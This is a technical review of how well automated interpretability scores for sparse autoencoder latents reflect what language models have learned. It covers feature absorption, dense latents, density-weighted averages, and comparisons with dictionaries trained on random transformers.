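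*A is for Absorption* gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise each of the 26 letters. It then looked for the SAE latent most similar to each letter's probe. The best latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81. None of the SAEs it tested on Gemma matched the probes, so the activations contained information about first letters that the best single latents didn't capture.

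The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly on "short". It therefore added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

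A toy example shows why training favours this. Suppose feature A means "starts with S" and feature B means the word "short", so B never occurs without A. If each has strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty when both features are present. A single latent that points along A + B reconstructs the same activation and adds only √2 (about 1.4). The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by using the combined latent on the word "short" and turning off the latent for A there.

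Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data of this kind. When four features occurred independently, it learned one clean latent for each. They then changed the data so that one feature, present 5 per cent of the time, occurred only alongside another, present 25 per cent of the time. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It still fired only on its own feature, so its specificity was perfect, but its sensitivity was only 80 per cent. An explainer shown only the text on which this latent fires could not detect the cases it misses.

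Absorption differs from ordinary splitting, which leaves each latent with a recognisable share of the concept. In one Gemma dictionary, one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L", so a slightly narrower explanation describes each correctly. After absorption, the correct explanation would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other words that have their own latents", and the list of exceptions could be long.

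Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. But the first-letter concepts they tested may be unusually prone to absorption, since any latent for a single word implies that word's first letter. The rate for concepts such as sarcasm or legal language could be lower.

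### Measuring sensitivity without an explanation

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often ordinary latents miss text they should fire on. They gave 15 excerpts that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use an explanation, so a badly written one can't lower the result.

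They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Automated score and sensitivity had a weak positive correlation of 0.24.

Tian and colleagues checked that the low figures weren't due to bad generated text. Human judges compared a latent's activating excerpts with a new text, without knowing where the new text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it.

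A failure rate of 6 per cent supports automated scores, but it comes from a favourable sample. The method excludes latents that fire too rarely and those that stop firing when the excerpt is cut to about 21 tokens, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents that Tian and colleagues sampled. Latents that depend on long contexts may well have more gaps.

The method also measures something narrower than sensitivity to the concept an explanation names. If the latent that fires on 2,000 of 10,000 occurrences fires only in newspaper headlines, GPT-4.1-mini would probably write more headlines, and the latent would get a high sensitivity. Someone who relied on the broad explanation would miss four-fifths of the concept's occurrences. Tian and colleagues saw a sign of this in early experiments, where adding automated explanations to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the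 latent, apparently because some explanations were too general.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. All seven SAE designs tested showed the same trend. This fits the finding that absorption is more common in wider dictionaries, and it is a problem for comparisons based on automated scores. Paulo and colleagues' wider dictionary had the higher median detection score, for example, but detection scores computed with random negatives barely fall when sensitivity does.

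### Latents that switch off when a phrase gets longer

If a latent stands for some property of shovels, it should presumably still fire when the shovel is yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by putting nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and comparing the latents active on each noun with and without up to five adjectives before it. Across 200 nouns and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents.

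Bolik and colleagues also scored the latents with a detection test. The latents that switched off scored only slightly lower on average than those that stayed on, and the difference was often within the error bars. So the score is a poor predictor of whether a latent will keep firing on its concept when the wording changes.

Absorption could account for some of the losses, with a latent for "yellow shovel" taking over from one for "shovel". It probably isn't the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. Interference between overlapping directions also seems to explain some of the losses. In the Gemma models, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to their firing threshold on the noun, which suggests that a small change was often enough to switch them off.

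Some of these losses are correct behaviour. A latent active on "shovel" might represent a noun directly after "a", in which case it should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The largest loss usually came with the first adjective, as expected if some latents respond to this kind of grammar. TopK autoencoders also keep a fixed number of latents active, so each newly active latent displaces another. The 20 to 60 per cent range is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of latents that wrongly miss their concept than as an estimate of it.

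### When a low score is the explainer's fault

A poor explanation can also give a good latent a low score. As the currency-symbol example showed, the score can depend heavily on a few words. Liu and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. They showed a language model its earlier explanations of a neuron with their scores and had it write a new one, usually for about five rounds. This raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The neurons did not change, so the gain came from better wording, although some of it could come from fitting the explanations to the test text.

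Tian and colleagues read the examples for SAE latents with high sensitivity but low automated scores. Most of these latents seemed interpretable to them, and they attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation. This check was informal, but it is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that scores for individual latents are unstable.

A low score is a reason to try other explanations before calling a latent polysemantic. If a better short phrase raises the score, the low score probably came from a poor explanation. If the score rises only when the explanation lists unrelated things, the latent probably responds to several concepts.

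## Dense latents that resist explanation

Published scores are usually averages over a random sample of latents, so they are evidence that a whole dictionary is monosemantic only if the sample represents it. Dense latents, which fire on more than about 10 per cent of tokens, are the main reason to doubt that it does. They make up less than 1 per cent of a typical dictionary, so a random sample often contains none of them, but they can account for a fifth of the latents active on a token.

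### How many latents are dense

Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents by hand in several TopK autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In every autoencoder, one of the two densest latents fired on about 40 per cent of tokens and was more active later in the text, while the other fired on about 35 per cent and was more active near the start. Another recurring latent responded to repetition and fired on about 20 per cent of tokens, but random examples of its firings usually looked unrelated.

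The number of dense latents depends on the design and sparsity of the autoencoder. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents with TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders than with Gated autoencoders, an earlier design that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The sparsest dictionaries had almost none.

A typical latent can fire less often even as the number of dense latents grows. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared autoencoders with an L0 of 32, including a new design that uses the language model's gradients to choose the active latents. The new design had a median latent density of 0.24 per cent, compared with 0.43 per cent for TopK, but it had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens.

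The best evidence on dense latents comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Sun and Stolfo studied the dictionaries of 16,384 latents for the 2B model. In the last layer, 21 dense latents of one kind made up 20 per cent of all the dense latents. This implies a total of about 105, or 0.6 per cent of the dictionary. Most layers probably have fewer, since the number rises in the last two.

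In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that dense latents tend to be less interpretable than others, though less so in sparser dictionaries. Their main ratings were unlikely to detect this because they included so few dense latents. Five people judged whether 405 randomly chosen latents, five from each of 81 autoencoders, were mostly monosemantic, and they rated the three autoencoder designs about equally. Fewer than 0.06 per cent of the latents were dense, so the expected number in that sample was below 0.25. The automated ratings covered 1,000 latents per autoencoder, which would include fewer than one dense latent on average. The finding that the three designs are about equally interpretable therefore doesn't account for their different numbers of dense latents.

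### Why an average hides them

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, and that 40 of the latents have a density of 0.3. These 40 make up only 0.24 per cent of the dictionary. But on average 40 × 0.3 = 12 of them are active on each token, which is a fifth of all the active latents. The probability that a random sample of 100 latents contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{40}{16{,}384}\right)^{100} \approx 0.78$$

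A sample would need about 1,200 latents to have a 95 per cent chance of including a dense one. Even with 105 dense latents, as in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a sample of 100 would miss them all about half the time.

Scoring every latent wouldn't help if researchers then reported only the average. If ordinary latents in this dictionary score 0.75 on detection and the dense ones score 0.50, which is no better than guessing, the average is 0.749. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires:

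$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here *p_i* is the density of latent *i* and *s_i* is its score. In the example, the weighted average is (48 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.50) / 60 = 0.70. The dense latents lower it by 0.05, which is more than the difference in median detection score that Paulo and colleagues found between dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

Smith and colleagues give the extreme hypothetical case of a dictionary with 100,000 latents for activations with 1,000 dimensions. Of these latents, 99,000 each fire on one particular pair of tokens, and the other 1,000 do all the reconstruction. The ordinary average interpretability score would be close to perfect, although the 1,000 latents that reconstruct the activations might be impossible to explain.

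The two averages also differed for dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary average showed no clear pattern, but the weighted average fell in nearly all designs as L0 rose. Latents that fired more often had lower scores at every level of sparsity. This is good evidence that an ordinary average makes a dictionary look more interpretable than the latents that fire on a random piece of text.

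Some studies leave frequent latents out of the sample. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that almost no latent in its high-frequency band was crisply interpretable, and then sampled 150 latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. That range suited its comparison of stable and unstable latents, but the resulting scores can't represent the whole dictionary.

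A dense latent's low score may also result partly from the test. Detection needs excerpts on which the latent doesn't fire. If firings were independent of each other, a latent with a density of 0.3 would not fire at all in only about one in 90,000 32-token excerpts. Real firings come in clusters, so such excerpts are more common than that, but they are still unusual text. Short excerpts also make the two densest latents in GPT-2 small hard to score, because their activity depends on how far into the text a token is, and a scorer can't determine that from 32 tokens in the middle of a document.

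### Training artefacts or real signals

One of the two main views of dense latents is that they are artefacts of training. Gao and colleagues often found pairs of latents among the ten densest whose decoder directions were almost exactly opposite. The less dense latent of each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The researchers conjectured that such pairs were symptoms of "optimization failure", in which one latent cancels out spurious activations of the other.

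The training objective does little to prevent this. Smith and colleagues point out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average density of the latents, not on how the firing is spread among them. In the made-up dictionary, the 40 dense latents add 12 to the L0, as much as 12,000 latents that each fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens. A dense latent will therefore remain after training if it reduces the reconstruction error enough, whether or not it represents anything.

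Sun and Stolfo argue instead that dense latents carry real signals. Their main experiment tested whether these latents come from the training or from the activations. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the directions that can be built by combining them. A new autoencoder trained on the activations with this subspace removed learned virtually no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also stabilized early in training, so longer training wouldn't remove them.

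This is strong evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents, but it doesn't show that each one represents a signal the model uses. An autoencoder that arbitrarily divided a real direction among its latents would give the same result.

Sun and Stolfo also explain the opposing pairs differently. They give each latent a score that is highest when some other latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights:

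$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)$$

Here *e* and *d* are a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9. A pair of near-identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and Stolfo found no such pairs. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents for a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as how far a token is from the middle of a text. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, the two latents in a pair never fire together. This counts against the idea that one cancels out the other's spurious activations, which would require both to be active on the same token.

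The workshop version also reports that training from a different random seed gives much the same subspace for the dense latents, but different individual latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) identifies a likely cause of some of this instability. In many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out, and training doesn't favour either solution.

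Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten models. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 latents that were partly aligned with the first principal component. At most 2.6 per cent of these had a close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about half of all latents. Some dictionaries also contained a latent that pointed almost exactly along the component, and those latents appeared in every run. The direction is real, but which latents represent it is often arbitrary. They grouped latents by direction, not density, so these results apply only to dense latents that help reconstruct this component.

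Gemma 2 was the least affected model family, and Sun and Stolfo did most of their work on Gemma 2 2B. Dense latents in other models may be harder to interpret.

Dense latents reflect directions that are active on much of the text, so dismissing them as noise is wrong. But an individual dense latent may be an arbitrary part of such a direction, in which case there is no reason to expect a good explanation of it.

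### What dense latents track

Sun and Stolfo sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Cut-off | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph latents before layer 10, text-position latents throughout |
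| Context binding | The topic that is currently active in a text | More than 75% of changed completions go the expected way | Mainly middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight in ten such directions | 40% of dense latents in layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it | 20% of dense latents in layer 25 |
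| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One opposing pair |

The alphabet latents have the clearest meaning. One fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. It could still score badly on detection, like the reputation latent that Paulo and colleagues found, because almost any text can come before a word that begins with R.

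Some of the nullspace latents seem to control how confident the model is. Their directions have little direct effect on which token comes next, and the text that activates them is hard to interpret. Sun and Stolfo removed the information along each of these directions and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Removing some of these latents changed the entropy much more than removing random latents did. The largest effect shrank substantially when they froze the rescaling step before the output, which suggests the model uses that step to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so belonging to this class doesn't explain what a latent does.

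The evidence for the remaining classes also varies. Some latents that track paragraphs did not respond to line breaks that Sun and Stolfo inserted artificially, so they seem to respond to real paragraphs and not just formatting. For the meaningful-word latents, part of speech predicts firing with an AUROC of about 0.8, which is well above chance but leaves many firings unexplained. Calling a latent "aligned with the first principal component" describes its geometry but not its meaning, and Sun and Stolfo say that such latents are generally not immediately interpretable.

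Even with these generous categories, Sun and Stolfo say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. They chose the cut-offs for illustration, and a few latents fit two classes. They think some of the unexplained latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and others may be combinations of the model's real dense features, because training does little to separate features that are so often active together.

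### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents are the most serious challenge to the idea that every useful latent has one meaning. They are active over long stretches of text and often come in opposing pairs, with one switching off and the other switching on as the topic changes. In one text, one latent in a pair seemed to track facts about a casino while the other tracked the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two seemed to track health care and a press conference.

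Sun and Stolfo tested whether these latents affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text and noted which phrases activated each latent in a pair. The model then continued the text under three conditions: normally, with one latent's direction added, and with the other's added. They set the strength at twice the latent's earlier activation in that text. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked it unclear.

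For several pairs, steering often moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had followed in that text. For the most clearly described pair in layer 13, 81.5 per cent of the changes that steering caused in Gemini's verdict were in the expected direction. Gemini called 2 to 5 per cent of the continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when it compared them with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts.

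Gemini's explanations changed in the same way. Given five examples from a single text, it described one latent as references to the *Beautiful Creatures* books. Given examples from another single text, it described the same latent as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or as trauma in children. When the examples came from several texts, it gave vague descriptions such as lists of related items.

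If Sun and Stolfo are right, these latents work like the word "it", which always does the same job but refers to different things in different texts. Changing such a latent would change the output predictably, but no single concept would be present whenever it fires. Its automated score would be low, because any specific explanation would fail on other texts and any general one would be too vague to predict much. The low score would be evidence that the latent doesn't stand for a fixed concept, but not that it is useless or a training error.

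The evidence isn't conclusive. The figures for unclear verdicts cover the 11 pairs for which steering worked best, so they probably overstate how well steering works for a typical pair. The experiment also has no baseline for ordinary latents, because it needs opposing pairs and ordinary latents mostly lack an opposite. Sun and Stolfo accept that the latents might instead represent something general and abstract that is hard to describe. They prefer the context-binding explanation because steering brings up such specific ideas from the text, which a general property wouldn't obviously do.

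### Penalising frequent latents

One could also train autoencoders so that dense latents don't appear. Smith and colleagues added a second term to the sparsity penalty of a JumpReLU autoencoder, which grows with the square of a latent's density. Up to a constant, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where *p_0* sets the density at which the second term starts to dominate. If *p_0* is 0.1, a latent with a density of 0.001 costs only 1 per cent more than it would under the L0 penalty, but a latent with a density of 0.3 costs four times as much.

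The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders. The weighted scores tended to be better than those of standard JumpReLU autoencoders, though Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. The ordinary average scores showed no clear improvement, which is expected if dense latents barely affect them.

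Smith and colleagues doubt that this improves the autoencoder. One worry is that the penalty may split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. In the example, the new penalty is 1.2 for one latent with a density of 0.3, but only 0.39 in total for ten latents with a density of 0.03. The L0 penalty would be 0.3 in both cases, so the new term strongly favors splitting.

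Splitting a dense latent into ten with the same poor score wouldn't raise the weighted average, because together they would count for as much as the original. The improvement therefore suggests that the latents that replaced the dense ones were easier to explain. But rarer latents may also be easier to score, so the improvement isn't necessarily progress. A commenter on the post argued that dense latents might be directions of a dense subspace that the model uses. In that case, splitting them would take the dictionary further from the model's own features, even if its scores improved. One of the researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible".

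Google DeepMind has since used a similar penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public release of autoencoders trained on the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* reports that an aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent with a density above 10 per cent. On a detection-style test for Gemma 3 1B, latents that fired more often still scored slightly lower.

Sun and Stolfo object to removing dense latents in this way because they think the signals are real and researchers should design autoencoders that can represent them. Delisle and Tan do this for one direction to remedy unstable latents. They remove the first principal component from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active latents, replacing the language model's activations with the autoencoder's output then damaged the model's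 predictions up to 44 per cent less. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a dictionary trained from another seed rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

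## Similar scores for dictionaries trained on random transformers

Weighting latents by how often they fire gives a fairer average score for a dictionary, but even a perfectly fair average doesn't show that the score depends on anything the language model learned. Researchers have tested whether it does by training SAEs on transformers with random weights and scoring the latents in the usual way.

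### Null models

A null model is a comparison case that lacks, by design, the property a measurement should detect. If the measurement gives the same result anyway, it must be picking up something else.

The best-known example in interpretability research concerns saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers, replaced their weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change completely once the learned weights are gone. Some methods passed this test, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced much the same maps when the upper layers were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a classifier. They had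 looked convincing because people expect an explanation of "bird" to trace the bird's outline.

A random transformer can serve as a control for automated interpretability scores. It processes ordinary text and has the usual architecture, but it has not been trained, so the scores of an autoencoder's latents on it must come from the text, the architecture, the autoencoder or the scoring method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead randomises the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged.

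### Shuffling the weights of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried the first of these controls in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

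The appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score on the simulation test than latents from the trained model. The trained model's latents had scored well above its neurons. So a dictionary trained on a model that had learned nothing would also have outscored those neurons, and that comparison was the main evidence for SAEs at the time.

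Bricken and colleagues explain the high median by dividing the latents into two groups. They call a latent "single token" if the most active token is the same in all 20 examples from its top activation interval. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they were purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest activations, which makes them very easy to explain and predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

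Suppose, for example, that single-token latents score 0.8 in both models, and that other latents score 0.5 in the trained model and 0.2 in the shuffled one. If 20 per cent of the trained model's latents and 70 per cent of the shuffled model's latents are single-token, the averages are 0.56 and 0.62. The shuffled model has the higher average even though its latents don't score higher in either group.

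The human ratings favoured the trained model. Many latents from the shuffled model scored 0, like the median neuron, and the rest clustered below the trained model's latents. But the rating scheme gives up to 3 of its 14 points for output tokens that fit the interpretation, and latents from a shuffled model can't get these points. Even a perfect single-token latent from the shuffled model could therefore score at most 11, while the trained model's median was 12. The gap between the trained model's latents and the better half of the shuffled model's latents could come largely from this rule.

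The output test separated the two models. Claude's median accuracy in judging which tokens a latent promotes was 50 per cent, the level of chance, for the shuffled model's latents and 74 per cent for the trained model's. This is expected, because random output weights promote random tokens. If a latent in the trained model fires on DNA and also promotes DNA, the agreement must come from the model.

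### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of this comparison, training SAEs on the residual stream of five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and retitled it before presenting it at ICLR 2026.

They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

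| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's weights before any training | Pythia's embeddings before any training |
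| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

The control uses a fully trained network. Unlike in the other versions, the same word gets a different random vector each time it appears, so the activations contain no information about the text. Heap and colleagues expected the control's latents to score at chance.

The TopK autoencoders had 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 random latents from each autoencoder, then used them in the fuzzing test. The later version of the paper adds detection scores.

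### The scores

The scores for trained and randomised models were far closer to each other than to the control's. The paper also gives individual scores for two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of each version of Pythia-6.9B. Averaging these gives eight latents per cell:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
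| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Eight latents are too few to rank the versions precisely, but in the full samples of 100, the trained version of Pythia-6.9B also seemed to score worse than the random versions in the later layers. Ranking the models by their scores in those layers would therefore put the random ones above the trained one.

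These latents also give rough values for the Bayesian calculation behind the premise. Ten of the 16 latents from the trained model scored at least 0.8, as did 37 of the 48 from the three randomised ones. Suppose someone picks a trained or a randomised model by tossing a coin, draws a latent from it and finds that it scores at least 0.8. The probability that the model was trained is then

$$\frac{10/16}{10/16 + 37/48} \approx 0.45$$

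This is slightly lower than the 50 per cent before the test.

In the models with 70 to 410 million parameters, scores fell in deeper layers for both trained and random versions, but in Pythia-1B they did not fall overall. Behaviour across layers was less consistent in the smaller models. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. The abstract of the published paper reports similar scores only "in many settings".

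Two standard measures of reconstruction, the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations and the share of variance explained, were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models, though often far lower for the control. Another common measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the autoencoder's output replaces its activations. It can't be used in this comparison because a random model already predicts text very badly.

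Heap and colleagues varied their set-up in several ways:

- On Pythia-160M, they used between 16 and 128 latents per dimension and either 16 or 32 active latents. The relative order of the versions stayed the same.
- On Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, they trained with a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and the results were qualitatively similar.
- On Pythia-1B, they trained very small autoencoders with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores were similar to those of the full-sized ones.

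The last result suggests that the scores are insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder as well as to the training of the model.

### Token-distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents from random models were simpler than those from trained models, even though they scored as well. To measure this, they calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, counting only its strongest examples, the entropy is

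$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally between four tokens has an entropy of log 4. The published values must be on a rescaled version of this measure, since none of the individual latents listed exceeds 0.74, even though some of them fire on a different token in every example. The same latents of Pythia-6.9B have these average entropies:

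| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the early layers, the latents of the trained and random models look alike, because many of the trained model's latents also respond to one word, such as "black" in layer 4. In later layers, the trained model's latents respond to many tokens, while those of the random models still respond to only one or two. The full samples show the same trend.

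High entropy alone doesn't show that a model has learned something, because the control's latents fire on arbitrary tokens and so have high entropy too. High entropy combined with a high score is better evidence. Heap and colleagues plotted score against entropy for Pythia-6.9B. The control's latents had high entropy and low scores, and for the randomised models, the score fell as entropy rose. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

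One of these, in layer 20, fires on parts of the names Dunham, Jolie and Colman. Its explanation is the beginnings of people's names, especially surnames, and it has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.64. Of the 16 latents from the trained model, four have an entropy above 0.4 and a score of at least 0.8. None of the 48 latents from the randomised models has an entropy above 0.4, and the two with the highest entropy score at most 0.66. These cut-offs suit this small sample and need testing on other latents, but the difference is large.

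Heap and colleagues say that entropy is not a direct measure of how abstract a latent is. It would miss an important kind of learned latent, one that responds to a single word in a particular context. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one of their larger dictionaries that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. These would all have an entropy near 0, as would a latent that fires on every "the", even though telling mathematical prose from a novel requires information from the surrounding words. Entropy therefore understates the difference between a trained model and a random one.

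### Why latents from random models are easy to explain

The scores are similar partly because the residual stream starts with the token's embedding, so later layers still contain information about which token it was. This holds even if the embeddings are untrained. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so each token has its own nearly perpendicular direction. The autoencoder for this model has 262,144 latents, more than five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000, which is enough to give most common tokens their own latent. For Pythia-70M, an autoencoder of the same relative size has only 32,768 latents, so some must cover several tokens. This fits Heap and colleagues' suggestion that scores rise with model size because latents in larger dictionaries are more specific.

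They offer two more general hypotheses. One is that the network's input is already in superposition and random layers preserve this. The other is that random layers amplify superposition or even create it.

Simple algebra supports the first hypothesis for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of sparse features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

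$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $z$ hasn't changed. Each feature is still active on the same inputs, so an autoencoder could in principle find latents that fire on the same inputs as those features.

Real layers also contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues passed 10,000 points made from three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random network with one hidden layer. In a plot of the inputs, the features looked like arms spreading from the centre. The arms were still visible in the outputs, with fewer points between them, which suggests the network may have sharpened the structure.

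Heap and colleagues then ran a larger test with 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. Autoencoders trained directly on this data recovered the true directions almost perfectly at the right sparsity penalty. The true directions are unknown once the data has passed through a random network, so they measured how few active latents an autoencoder needed to reconstruct its input to a given accuracy. They compared this with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread.

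Before passing through a random network, the artificial data needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct than the noise did. Afterwards, the two were much closer, because a random network's output was fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely whatever the input. Real word vectors and Pythia's own embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. These results favour the second hypothesis, but the small networks had no attention or residual stream, and Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which mechanism matters more in a transformer.

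Amplification could help explain why random models' activations are easy to reconstruct, but it can't account for the interpretability scores on its own. If a network makes sparse structure out of noise, that structure is unrelated to the text, so no explanation based on the text could predict it. The control shows this, since its latents scored no better than guessing even though its activations passed through a complete trained network. High scores require the input to carry some information about the text, and a fixed vector for each token is enough.

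### Whether single-token latents deserve their scores

One could defend the scores by arguing that a latent for the word "vegetables" is monosemantic even in a random model. It fires on one thing, the explanation names that thing, and the scorer correctly predicts when it fires. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter notes that the sampled latents from the random models all respond to single tokens. The thread's title compares the result to an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show activity until researchers corrected the statistics.

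This is a good defence of the score as a measure of how well an explanation fits a latent. But a high score still doesn't show that the model learned the feature, because a latent for one word could come from a lookup table. A researcher who finds that a model can tell "vegetables" from other words knows little more about what it has learned.

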